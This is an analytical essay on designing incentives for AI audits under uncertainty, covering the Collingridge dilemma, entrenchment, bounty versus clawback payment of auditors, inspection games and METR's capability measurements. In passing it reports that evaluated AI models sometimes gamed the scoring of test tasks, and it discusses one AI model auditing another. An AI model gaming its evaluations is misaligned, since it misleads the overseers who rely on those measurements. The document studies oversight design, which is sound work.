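# Designing audit incentives for AI under uncertainty about future capabilities and risks

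## Setting audit rules before the risks are known

In an AI audit, someone outside the company that builds and releases an AI system (the developer) checks the developer's systems or practices against a stated standard. Governments want AI audits for roughly the same reason that investors want audits of accounts, which is that the company knows much more about its product than outsiders do and benefits from making it look good. But an audit achieves little unless the auditor has a reason to look hard and the developer has a reason to care about the findings. Those reasons come from audit incentives, which are any payments, penalties, legal benefits or market permissions (such as a licence to sell) that change how well auditors audit or how safely developers behave.

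The right fine, the right fee for an auditor who finds a fault, and the level of danger at which a system should need a licence all depend on what AI systems can do and how much harm they might cause. Nobody knows either with confidence for systems that do not yet exist. A government can wait until it knows more, but meanwhile the companies and their products become established. A rule that would have been easy to impose at the start then becomes harder to impose, because customers, investors and whole industries depend on things as they are.

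### What the government, the auditor and the developer know

The developer knows how it trained a system, what its own tests found and how much effort it put into safety. It may also have stronger models that it has not released. The auditor knows which tests it ran, which it skipped and which odd results it did not follow up. The government knows how strictly it means to enforce its rules, and it may have intelligence about hostile states or criminals that neither company has seen. It receives a report, but it usually does not observe the developer's effort or the auditor's.

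A clean report is hard to interpret when a government cannot tell a diligent auditor from a lazy one. Suppose that one developer in five behaves unsafely and that auditors never raise false alarms. The chance that a developer with a clean report is unsafe then depends on the detection rate, the probability that an auditor finds unsafe conduct when it is present. That chance is about 2% if the detection rate is 90%, and 11% if the detection rate is 50%. Because of this problem, Bova and colleagues built a formal model around auditors' pay.

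Sometimes the developer does not know the risks either. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a regulator facing a company that learns privately about a technology's harms and benefits while developing it. They point out that regulators often cannot tell in advance what the industry will learn, how quickly, or whether it can learn anything useful. A rule that pays the developer to reveal its private knowledge does not help when the developer has none.

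### Paperwork, outcomes and the system itself

In a paperwork audit, auditors read the developer's safety policies, test records and meeting minutes, and check whether the company did what it promised. This is fairly cheap, and a competent firm can do it without running the model. But a dangerous system can pass if the company faithfully followed a bad policy.

An outcome audit examines the accidents, complaints, misuse and losses that follow a product's release. It uses evidence of real harm, which laboratory tests can only approximate, but that evidence arrives after people have been exposed to the product. For rare but very large harms, an accident-free record is weak evidence of safety.

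In a system audit the auditor tests the model directly and may also inspect its training, question staff and read internal results. This is the most informative kind of audit before release and the most expensive, because the auditor needs skilled people, computing power and access to secrets. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the non-profit evaluator METR, describes what it takes to measure a single property of a model, the difficulty of the tasks it can complete. METR runs the model about 1,000 times on a set of tasks. Software and staff then look for runs in which the model gamed the scoring, and several human reviewers check the suspicious ones. The process takes at least one to two weeks, on top of the earlier work of paying professionals to attempt the same tasks for comparison. A full system audit would have to cover much more than this one property. Even with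 this narrower scope, METR cannot cover every model. When it updated the page in May 2026, it had published no result for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

Auditors may also have to accept limits on what they can publish in exchange for access, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates. METR's staff had unusually deep access to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research and development. In return, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended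 on them, so readers know that most of the best evidence is missing. Deep access narrowed the gap between what METR and Anthropic knew, but much of that evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers on both sides remained quite unsure how to put it together.

Legislators who write "audit" into a statute have to decide which of these examinations to require, as the drafters of Illinois and European Union laws on outside assessment did.

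### The Collingridge dilemma

The conflict between waiting for evidence of harm and acting while control is still easy is much older than modern AI. Its best-known statement is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could still redirect it but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once those effects are plain, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, traces the dilemma to the way technologies normally develop. Early versions are still changing, and their effects show only when companies turn them into products, sell them widely and embed them in social and economic life, which also makes them harder to control.

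One of the book's examples is energy planning. Planners forecast the demand for electricity generously, just in case, and build large central power stations to meet the forecast. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more. The forecast then looks correct, partly because of the planners' own decision, and they do it again. Collingridge called this the hedging circle. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that the planners think of error mainly as a failure to supply the demand they expect, so enlarging the existing system seems less risky than investing in efficiency or in smaller, scattered plants. A government that considered only the harm of falling behind in AI, and never the harm of going too fast, could get caught in the same circle.

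Collingridge's remedy is to prefer decisions that will be cheap to correct if they prove wrong, which does not depend on better forecasting. The control cost of a decision is the cost of applying a remedy after a mistake is found. Where nobody can estimate that cost beforehand, Collingridge recommended options with low fixed costs, because abandoning them wastes less. It also matters how long an error takes to discover and correct, and how much worse off it leaves society than the correct choice would have. If both are small, a wrong decision makes little difference. Collingridge also wanted to keep several technical options open. Many small units give more freedom to change course than a few huge ones, though they sacrifice economies of scale. The cautionary cases in Collingridge's work, including nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the US space shuttle, had long lead times, large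 units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure.

Audit rules can also turn out to be wrong, so the same criterion applies to them. Suppose a statute prescribes one particular safety test. Audit firms hire and train for it, developers tune their systems to pass it, and both have an interest in keeping it even after it stops measuring anything important. A statute that sets the goal and lets an agency replace the test every year is easier to correct, but it leaves developers less sure what they will have to satisfy and gives them a chance to lobby every year.

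Genus and Stirling report the objection that the contrast between early and late is too simple, since people shape a technology continuously and there is a long middle period in which they know something and can still change something. This seems right, but it only weakens the dilemma, which then depends on how knowledge and influence change over that period. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge gave no guidance on how to identify the people whom a technology affects, or how to give them influence when others hold most of the power. That is a more serious problem for his remedy, because even a decision that is easy to correct will stay in place unless somebody with the authority to correct it wants to.

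Collingridge was also wary of relying on a few experts. This danger is known as the "Kehoe problem", after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure. An AI regulator runs a similar risk if only a handful of organisations can carry out a system audit.

### How AI could become entrenched

A technology is entrenched when users, firms and institutions depend on it so much that changing it is slow or costly. An AI product can become entrenched in several ways, which require different responses.

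A hospital that has rebuilt its record-keeping around one company's model must move data, retrain staff and repeat its safety checks before it can use another. If it has also dismissed the people who used to do the work, it may have nothing to switch back to, and an order to suspend the model would harm patients immediately. A regulator can reduce both switching costs and dependence while they are still small, for example by requiring that customers be able to move their data and keep a fallback.

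Market power makes an AI developer harder to bar, because its customers have few alternatives. Barring one of twenty developers with similar systems harms few customers, but barring one of two removes half the supply, and both companies know that the government would find this threat hard to carry out. Developers can also gain political influence, because employees, shareholders and customers who would lose from a rule have reason to oppose it, and a large company can pay for lobbying that a small one cannot.

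Competition can add to the problem even when no company dominates. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge argued that rivalry between firms or states can narrow the range of options, because competitors concentrate on doing better along the current path and stop asking whether it is the right one.

### What waiting is worth

An invented example illustrates the dilemma. Suppose an AI technology has probability *q* of being dangerous, and will do $100 billion of harm if it is. An audit regime costs $2 billion. If the government starts the regime now, it prevents $60 billion of the harm. If the government waits, it learns whether the technology is dangerous and pays for a regime only if it is, but by then the technology is entrenched and the regime prevents only $20 billion of the harm.

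Acting now costs 2 for certain and saves 60 with probability *q*, so on average it is worth 60*q* − 2. Waiting is worth 20 − 2 = 18 if the danger is real and nothing otherwise, so 18*q* on average. Acting now is better when

60*q* − 2 > 18*q*, that is, when *q* > 2/42, or about 4.8%.

The threshold is low, even though waiting brings perfect knowledge, because one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If the danger proves unreal, a government that acted early has lost 2. If the danger proves real, a government that waited ends up with 18 instead of 58, a loss of 40. Acting early is therefore better on average when the odds that the danger is real exceed one to twenty.

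Now suppose that influence does not fade, and that a late regime also prevents 60. Waiting is then worth 58*q*. The difference between that and 60*q* − 2 is 2(1 − *q*), which is never negative, so waiting is never the worse choice, however likely the danger. The argument for early rules therefore needs more than a serious risk. It needs influence that fades, and the speed of fading moves the threshold a long way:

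| Harm that a late regime prevents | Acting now is better once *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 60 (influence does not fade) | never |
| 50 | 16.7% |
| 40 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 0 | 3.3% |

People who agree about the danger of AI can thus disagree about early regulation because they disagree about entrenchment. Those who expect customers to keep switching easily between developers are near the top of the table, while those who expect two or three companies to become indispensable within a few years are near the bottom.

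The example assumes that delay always settles the question, which favors waiting. If there is only an even chance that the evidence is clear by the later date, the value of waiting halves to 9*q*, because without clear evidence a late regime is not worth its cost when *q* is small. The threshold then drops to 2/51, or 3.9%. The example also assumes that the early regime works as well as an informed one and costs no more, which favors acting now. If a clumsy early regime costs 10, because it also holds up useful products, while a better-informed late one still costs 2, the threshold rises to 10/42, or nearly 24%.

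### The pace of AI and the evidence dilemma

Both adjustments are relevant to AI, where capabilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The most familiar measure is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then fits a curve relating an AI model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended.

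In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows roughly tenfold in a year. If the trend held, a law that took two years to go from first draft to first audit would apply to models with horizons about a hundred times as long as those its drafters had in mind.

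In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too short to test the strongest models properly. Longer tasks would fix this for a while, but they are slower and more expensive to calibrate against people. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), tests how much the uncertainty in the human times matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individuals would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A government can therefore rely on the trend more than on any single figure. If a rule took effect at a fixed time horizon, an error of a factor of 2.3 would shift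 the date by about four months at the current pace.

Work without a checkable answer is even harder to measure. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them clearly useful; models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But on coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. It is unclear how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to tasks without a checkable answer. This matters to an auditor because much dangerous conduct would require judgment as well as code. A longer time horizon shows that a model could do more, for good or ill, but capability is not the same as risk, so *q* still has to be estimated from other evidence.

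AI capabilities advance quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to emerge. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 independent experts helped to produce and whose latest edition came out in February 2026, calls this the "evidence dilemma". As Government Transformation's *AI Safety Report warns governments risk falling behind accelerating capabilities* summarises it, policymakers who act too slowly may expose citizens to harm, but those who act without a solid technical understanding may produce poorly designed rules. A United Nations scientific panel gave a stronger warning about delay in July 2026, saying that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, as reported in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

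AI adds a difficulty to Collingridge's dilemma. Collingridge assumed that regulators would eventually learn a technology's effects, but a new generation of AI models may replace the old one before anybody has finished studying it. A government that waits may therefore learn a great deal about systems that no longer matter. This weakens the case for waiting, but it also makes early rules more likely to be clumsy, and no general argument shows which effect is larger.

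### What "robust" can mean

The example so far assumes that the government knows *q*, but real governments don't. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a 2023 survey in which experts and forecasters estimated the most extreme risks from AI. The 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100. If those estimates were 0.1% and 10%, the government in the example should wait under one and act under the other.

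A common response is to look for a robust design, a rule that performs acceptably across many possible states of the world. "Robust" has several meanings, which can lead to different rules.

The designer may judge each rule by its worst case and pick the one whose worst result is least bad. Koh and Sanguanmoo take this approach, looking for the rule that gives the regulator the best result when the company's learning goes in the way that hurts the regulator most. In the invented example, if the danger is real, the government that acted now bears 40 of remaining harm and 2 of costs, 42 in all, while the government that waited bears 82. If the danger is unreal, the totals are 2 and 0. Acting now has the smaller worst-case total, so the method favours it even if *q* is one in a million. The main objection to the method is that it can justify heavy spending against dangers that hardly anyone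 believes in. The result also depends on what the designer counts. If the designer leaves out the remaining harm and counts only the net benefit of the regime, the worst result is −2 for acting and 0 for waiting, so the method favours waiting.

Robustness may instead mean a good average over a wide range of risk levels. The designer gives each level a weight and chooses the rule with the best weighted result. With equal weight on 0.1% and 10%, the average probability is about 5%, and acting now comes out slightly ahead of waiting, at 1.03 against 0.91. Putting a little more weight on 0.1% makes waiting the better choice. Averaging keeps unlikely dangers from dominating the decision, but it again requires the designer to say how likely each level of risk is, which nobody knows.

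Ease of revision, the third meaning, is closest to Collingridge. Suppose the government pays for the early regime in two instalments of 1 and can cancel the second if the danger turns out to be unreal. With this option, a needless regime wastes 1 instead of 2, which lowers the threshold for acting from 4.8% to about 2.4%. The government saves the second instalment only if it notices that the danger is unreal and closes the regime, even though the audit firms that earn money from it will want it to continue.

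## Paying auditors by bounty or by clawback

A government that cannot tell a good auditor from a lazy one can still pay for results. It might offer a bounty payment, which an auditor receives only when it catches a developer behaving unsafely. Or it might make a clawback payment to every auditor and take the money back from any that missed unsafe conduct. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Both eyes open*, argue that bounties are a bad bargain, even though they cost nothing until an auditor finds something. In their model, bounties leave the market with lazy auditors and unsafe developers, while a large enough clawback sustains good auditing much of the time. They call the bounty scheme "Adversarial Incentives" and the clawback scheme "Vigilant Incentives". In their preprint, *Both Eyes Open* (2023), they called the bounty scheme "Bounty Incentives".

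The government first announces the payment and requires every developer to use an auditor. Each auditor then decides whether to invest in good tools and skilled staff. Developers, unlike the government, see that decision before choosing how to behave. A developer can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditional, which means safe only under a good auditor.

### The race between developers

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) provides the developers' side of the model. Two developers race to be first with a valuable new AI capability. A safe developer needs *W* rounds of work and pays a small safety cost in each. An unsafe developer avoids that cost and works *s* times as fast, so it beats a safe rival and takes the whole prize, *B*. But with probability *r*, skipping safety causes a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Two developers who behave alike have equal chances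 of winning.

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a prize worth 100 per round of safe work, a safety cost of 1, a speed advantage of 1.5 and a disaster risk of 60%. Two safe developers then earn 49 each per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one finishes in two-thirds of the time, which raises the prize to 150 per round. It avoids disaster only 40% of the time, so it earns 60 on average. Two unsafe developers earn 30 each. Skipping safety work pays better whatever the rival does, so both developers skip it and earn 30 instead of 49.

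A good auditor in this example catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time. The auditor or the government then holds that developer to half the speed of a safe one, which leaves it a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival. Bova and colleagues preferred a slowdown to a ban because it is very hard to bar companies from markets where they have a strong foothold. The developer's earnings per round become:

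| Developer's choice | Lazy auditor, safe rival | Lazy auditor, unsafe rival | Good auditor, safe rival | Good auditor, unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 49 | −1 | 49 | 39 |
| Unsafe | 60 | 30 | 44 | 25 |

These figures use the formulas of Bova and colleagues, but include the speed advantage in an unsafe developer's earnings against a safe rival, as Han and colleagues do. The printed table in Bova and colleagues omits it. A developer earns more by being unsafe under a lazy auditor and safe under a good one, so the conditional strategy is the best of the three.

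Not every level of risk produces this trap. If we ignore the small safety cost, developers do better when all are safe than when all are unsafe if

*r* > 1 − 1/*s*,

which is 33% for a speed advantage of 1.5. But a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe will choose safety only if

*r* > 1 − 1/(3*s*),

or 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these two values the dilemma zone, because society would prefer safe developers there but competition produces unsafe ones. Below the zone society prefers speed, and an auditor who slows developers down causes overregulation. "Society" means only the developers' combined earnings in this calculation. Harm to anybody else does not count, so a government that cares about bystanders would want safety at lower levels of risk too.

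By the same even-odds test, the auditor in the example needs to catch only about 42% of unsafe developers to deter them, rather than 60%. Below that rate, an auditor can spend a lot of money on its tools without changing what developers do, because they would still rather risk being caught.

### What each auditor earns

Bova and colleagues assume that a lazy auditor makes a profit of 0 on each developer it audits and a good one makes −1. Good auditing costs more in staff and tools, and developers may also pay more to auditors they expect to be lenient. The units are arbitrary, so if the profit gap is $10 million, the payment of 1.2 in the main example is $12 million per developer. If the government paid every auditor that sum unconditionally, the lazy auditor would still earn 1 more than the good one, so the government has to tie the payment to something it can observe.

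For simplicity, the lazy auditor never catches anyone. Its profits and those of a good auditor with a 60% detection rate are then:

| Developers are | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, lazy auditor | Clawback, good auditor | Clawback, lazy auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Conditional | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The −0.57 reflects how often a good auditor facing unsafe developers keeps its clawback payment. The probability is 0.6², or 36%, apparently because two developers are racing and the auditor has to catch both.

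A bounty of 1.2 is too small to cover the cost of good auditing even when every developer is unsafe, since a 60% chance of 1.2 is worth only 0.72. This result depends on the size of the bounty. A bounty above 1.67 would make good auditing profitable in a market full of unsafe developers, and Bova and colleagues accept that bounties have short-run appeal there. But a larger bounty would not improve the result in the last row of the table, where developers respond to the quality of the audit.

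### Why bounties undermine themselves

An auditor that thinks ahead predicts how developers will react to each of its options, then picks the one that earns it more, a method called backward induction. In the dilemma zone, if the detection rate is high enough to deter, developers will be safe if the auditor is good and unsafe if it is lazy. Under the bounty, a good auditor therefore has nobody to catch and earns −1, while a lazy auditor faces unsafe developers but catches none of them and earns 0, so the auditor chooses to be lazy and the developers choose to be unsafe.

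Raising the bounty, even a hundredfold, does not encourage good auditing. The bounty pays auditors for catching unsafe developers, but good auditing deters developers from being unsafe, so a good auditor has no one to catch and collects nothing. If lazy auditors occasionally catch an unsafe developer, a larger bounty makes matters worse, because only they collect it.

The clawback reverses the auditor's choice. A good auditor deters developers from unsafe conduct, so there is nothing to miss. It keeps the payment of 1.2 and makes a profit of 0.2. When the auditor is lazy, developers act unsafely, and the auditor misses it, loses the payment and earns 0.

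How large does the payment have to be? Call it *g*, and let *d* be the lazy auditor's detection rate, which need not be zero. A good auditor earns *g* − 1. A lazy one keeps the payment only if it catches both unsafe developers, so it earns *gd*² on average. Good auditing is the better choice when

*g* − 1 > *gd*², that is, when *g* > 1/(1 − *d*²).

If the profit gap isn't 1, it replaces the 1 in the numerator. When lazy auditors catch nobody, the payment only has to exceed the gap. When they catch half of the unsafe developers, it has to be more than a third larger than the gap. With a gap of 1, a payment of 1.2 is enough as long as lazy auditors catch fewer than about 41% of unsafe developers. Bova and colleagues point out that choosing a payment therefore means deciding how much better good auditing must be than lazy auditing to be worth buying.

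The good auditor's detection rate does not appear in the condition. That rate affects only whether developers are deterred. Once they are, the auditor is paid for a clean market whether it could have caught 50% or 90% of offenders.

The weak point is the government's ability to discover what an auditor missed, which the model assumes is perfect. Suppose the government discovers a miss only with probability *m*, and lazy auditors catch nobody. A lazy auditor then keeps the payment with probability 1 − *m*, so the payment has to exceed 1/*m* times the profit gap. If the government discovers half of the misses, it must pay more than twice the profit gap. If it pays 1.2 times the gap, it must discover more than 83% of misses. This is hard for AI systems, whose harms may appear years after release or be difficult to trace to a particular developer. By the time a harm is discovered and traced,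 the audit firm may have spent the money or closed. Bova and colleagues say the scheme needs a government that understands the newest systems and can monitor developers independently.

A fine on top of the clawback would partly make up for this. For example, adding a fine of 5 to the payment of 1.2 lowers the required discovery rate from 83% to 16%. When Bova and colleagues added a penalty for negligent auditors to their model, lazy auditing disappeared at all but the lowest levels of risk. But even good auditors miss things, and some may stay out of the market for fear that an honest mistake would ruin them.

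### How good auditing spreads and then lapses

Backward induction assumes that auditors foresee how developers will react, but in a new market they may not. Bova and colleagues therefore also used evolutionary game theory, in which players learn by copying whoever is doing well. Their analysis has four steps.

1. All 50 auditors make the same choice and all 50 developers follow the same strategy. Two kinds of auditor and three kinds of developer give six possible states of the market.
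2. One auditor or developer tries something different. These experiments are so rare that the market always settles down before the next one.
3. Players copy one another. A randomly chosen player looks at a random peer and is more likely to adopt its strategy the better that peer is doing. Bova and colleagues set the strength of this tendency so that a player has about a 90% chance of copying a peer whose payoff is one standard deviation higher.
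4. Either the experiment dies out or everybody adopts it, which moves the market to another state. The probabilities of all these moves determine how much time the market spends in each state in the long run.

An auditor's profit does not depend on what other auditors do, so the chance that a single experimenting auditor converts the other 49 has a simple form:

(1 − e^(−*βa*)) / (1 − e^(−50*βa*)),

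where *a* is the profit advantage of the new choice and *β* measures how strongly players respond to profits. With no advantage, the new choice takes over by luck one time in 50. A small advantage goes a long way. If auditors who see the new choice adopt it 52.5% of the time instead of 50%, its chance of taking over rises from 2% to nearly 10%. An equally small disadvantage cuts it to 0.07%.

Under the bounty, a market with good auditors does not last. Once developers become safe, either always or conditionally, auditors run out of unsafe developers to catch, so lazy auditing spreads. Conditional developers immediately become unsafe again, while always-safe developers lose the race to unsafe ones and eventually copy them. The market then stays in this state. In the dilemma zone, almost no auditor invests in quality in the long run, and developers behave as they would without audits.

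Under the clawback, the market has good auditors and conditional developers much more of the time. But while auditors are good, conditional and always-safe developers behave identically and earn the same, so one strategy can replace the other by chance. If all developers become always safe, a lazy auditor no longer misses anything and earns 1.2, while a good auditor earns 0.2. Auditors then learn to be lazy, which makes cutting corners profitable for developers again.

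Once developers have become always unsafe, good auditing takes time to return. A single auditor that switches to good auditing earns −0.57, while its lazy peers earn 0, so good auditing does not spread. It can spread only after conditional developers replace the always-unsafe ones by chance, which is possible because the two behave alike under lazy auditors. Good auditors then earn 0.2, against 0 for lazy ones, and can take over again.

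The relapse happens because a clean record looks the same whether a good auditor deterred the developers or a lazy one happened to have safe clients. A government could tell these cases apart by planting a known fault in a sample of systems, or by having someone else measure the systems again. Neither check is part of the model, but either would cost a lazy auditor money even if every developer in the market were safe.

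The results hold under many but not all changes to the numbers. The clawback fails when the profit gap is larger than the payment, while good auditing is the norm when there is no gap. The clawback works less well when players copy success less reliably. It also works less well when lazy auditors catch more, because there is then less difference between good and lazy auditors to reward. Cutting the number of auditors from 50 to 10 made no difference, although Bova and colleagues expect that it would if auditors competed directly. Cutting the number of developers to 10 weakened the scheme, because developers' behaviour became noisier and fewer auditors were good in the dilemma zone, where they were most needed. This is the more worrying case for the most advanced AI, which only a few companies build. However, Bova and colleagues concede that large companies may plan ahead more and copy less,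 and that backward induction may then be the better guide. It predicts good auditing under the clawback, with no relapse.

### Splitting the money

A government might want to combine the two schemes, with a steady payment to keep auditors in business and a bonus for real discoveries. Bova and colleagues tried this with a total budget of 1.2. Good auditing collapsed when 20% of the money went to bounties. At 10%, it survived but reduced risk slightly less than a pure clawback did.

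The mixture seems to have failed mainly because the total payment was too small. A good auditor that deters everyone collects only the clawback part. With 20% set aside for bounties, that part is 0.96, which is less than the profit gap of 1. With 10% set aside, it is 1.08, which is more. A government that raised the total above 1.25 could spend 20% of it on bounties and still satisfy the backward-induction condition, although the bounties would add no benefit in this case.

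Adding a bounty does harm if lazy auditors catch some offenders, because they then collect bounties that good auditors never receive. If lazy auditors catch 30% of offenders, a pure clawback has to exceed 1.10, but a package with a 20% bounty share has to exceed 1.50.

Bounties have two other drawbacks that the model leaves out. When developers are mostly safe, an auditor can earn a bounty only by exaggerating or inventing a fault, and a few exposed fakes would ruin the reputation of auditing as a whole. Bounties also set auditors against developers, although many of those who care most about AI safety work for developers and could be useful allies. Bova and colleagues add that a government can create a bounty by accident. If an official rating gives auditors more credit for exposing unsafe developers and also helps them win contracts, an auditor whose clients are all safe is at a disadvantage.

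### Bug bounties

Many technology companies pay outside researchers who report security flaws in their products. OpenAI started such a programme for its AI services in 2023. These bug bounties also pay only for discoveries, yet Bova and colleagues cite evidence that researchers keep finding flaws through them, at about the cost of a few extra software engineers.

Bug bounties differ from the audit model mainly in what happens to the company. The company offers the reward because it wants to know about the flaw, and it normally isn't punished when someone finds one, though it has to fix it. It therefore has little reason to behave differently when skilled researchers are looking. Skilled researchers also tend to earn more than unskilled ones, whereas in the audit model higher quality loses the auditor money.

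Another difference limits the case against bounties. Security flaws are mostly mistakes, which a company cannot simply stop making when it hears that a good researcher has arrived, whereas unsafe conduct in the audit model is a choice that the developer can reverse at once. Much that could go wrong with an AI system is closer to a mistake, such as a dangerous ability that the developer never intended and did not look for. Good auditors would keep finding such faults as long as developers kept building new systems, and a bounty could keep paying them.

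Bug bounties are still not a substitute for audits. They find individual vulnerabilities, but they may miss problems in a system's basic design, and they do not show that a developer meets a standard. Bova and colleagues also warn that if a regulator punished companies based on bug reports, the incentives would start to resemble those in their model, and bounty programmes could fail in the same way.

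### When developers cannot see how good the audit is

The case against bounties depends on developers knowing how good their auditor is before they act. Inspection games, an older family of models, drop this assumption. In these games, an inspector decides whether to inspect and a citizen decides whether to break a rule, each without seeing the other's choice.

Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) set out the standard inspection game in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*. Suppose a citizen gains 4 by breaking the rule but incurs a penalty of 10 if an inspector is looking. The inspector loses 1 by inspecting and receives a reward of 4 if there is a violation to find. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If citizens always obey, inspectors stop inspecting, and if inspectors stop, citizens stop obeying. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random,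 with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options.

A citizen is indifferent when the gain from a violation equals the expected penalty, so the probability of inspection is 4/10, or 40%. An inspector is indifferent when the cost of inspecting equals the expected reward, so the probability of a violation is 1/4, or 25%. Doubling the penalty to 20 cuts inspections to 20% but leaves violations at 25%. Tsebelis (1990) concluded that, for crime in general, more severe penalties have no effect on offending at equilibrium under a wide range of conditions. In AI audits, the equivalent would be auditors checking less after a government imposes a tougher slowdown on unsafe developers.

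A reward for catching violations has the opposite effect. Doubling it from 4 to 8 cuts violations from 25% to 12.5%. Bounties work in this game because a developer that cannot see whether the auditor is diligent never stops committing violations entirely, so there are always some for the auditor to catch and be paid for.

In a game of this kind with one developer per auditor and Bova and colleagues' numbers, good auditing costs 1 more than lazy auditing and catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time. With a bounty of 10, good auditing therefore breaks even when one developer in six is unsafe. A clawback of 10 has the same break-even point, because under either scheme the auditor is 10 better off catching an unsafe developer than missing it, and its diligence affects its income in no other way. The clawback does better in Bova and colleagues' model because a visibly good auditor also changes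 what the developer does, and only the clawback rewards the auditor for that. If developers cannot see audit quality, the main remaining difference is that the clawback costs the government more.

Laboratory experiments support parts of this theory. In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009), some of the 196 participants could steal money from each other, and the others could pay to catch them. Heavier punishment reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but it also reduced theft, which the theory does not predict. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015) reports a later experiment with 200 people that raised the inspectors' incentives. Theft fell, as predicted, but inspections rose, although the theory predicts no change. People respond to the other side's incentives, as the theory predicts, but also to their own, and they learn slowly. A government should therefore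 expect tougher penalties on developers to deter some violations but also to weaken auditing somewhat.

Ishikawa and Fontanari found another reason to doubt the paradox. In their simulations, 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors copied more successful peers until each group had settled on a single behaviour. Violations nearly always died out when the penalty was either very large or barely larger than the gain from breaking the rule. They were most likely to take over when the penalty was moderate. But these players only copy, so a behaviour that disappears can never return. A developer can think of cutting corners without having seen a competitor do it, so the simulations are better evidence about how long a period without violations might last than about whether violations would end permanently.

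They also studied the case in which inspectors are very scarce compared with citizens, and found that the penalty stopped mattering. If violations were common enough at the start to make inspection profitable, inspectors became active and violations disappeared. Otherwise, inspectors gave up and violations took over. The bounty fails in much the same way, because an inspector paid for each violation caught cannot make a living in a market that is already fairly safe.

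The same trade-off appears when one AI model checks another. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, analyse a "solver" model that answers questions and an "auditor" model that decides whether to check the answers, and they find that stronger penalties for the solver weaken the auditor's incentive to check. Their version includes a cost for false alarms, which matters for the problem of invented faults. At equilibrium the solver behaves well with probability

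(reward for a catch − cost of checking) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

With a reward of 4, a checking cost of 1 and no cost for false alarms, that is 75%. If each false alarm costs the auditor 1, it falls to 60%, and the reward has to rise to 7 to bring it back to 75%. Fining auditors for false accusations discourages faked findings, but it also makes honest checking less attractive, so the government has to pay more for genuine findings.

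Because this game has no stable equilibrium, Agarwal and colleagues used a controller to adjust the rewards as the two models learned. In programming tests with a small language model, this reduced hallucinations, meaning confident wrong answers, by up to 52%. A legislature cannot revise auditors' pay nearly as often, but an agency with the power to set rates could revise it every year.

Much therefore depends on whether developers can tell how good an audit will be. They probably can once it is under way, because they work with the auditor for weeks and soon notice how many people it sends and what those people ask for. But a developer may have made its most important safety decisions months earlier, while training the system, before it knew who would audit the system or how closely.

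A government can influence this by having auditors commit in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector who has a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. In *Inspection games with long-run inspectors*, Andreozzi (2010) similarly found that a single inspector who plans for the long run and faces many short-sighted offenders does as well without a binding promise as one who could commit to a probability of inspection. For AI, auditors could publish their budgets, staffing and hours of access before a developer starts training a system. They would still have to keep the tests secret, or developers could prepare only for those tests.

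## Paying auditors when the level of risk is unknown

The clawback scheme sustained good auditing much of the time in an example where the risk of disaster was 60% and cutting corners made a developer 1.5 times as fast. A real government would not know either number. If both are far from those values, paying for good audits may achieve nothing, or may slow down developers that society would prefer to move faster.

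### Deriving the dilemma zone

At a speed advantage of 1.5, the dilemma zone runs from a risk of 33% to one of 78%. To see where its edges come from, let *p* be the chance that an unsafe developer avoids disaster, so that the risk is 1 − *p*. Count earnings as a fraction of the prize per round of safe work, and ignore the small cost of safety. Two safe developers then earn 1/2 each. Two unsafe ones finish *s* times as fast but keep the prize only with probability *p*, so they earn *ps*/2 each. If society wants the developers' combined earnings to be as high as possible, it prefers safety when 1/2 > *ps*/2, that is, when

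*p* < 1/*s*.

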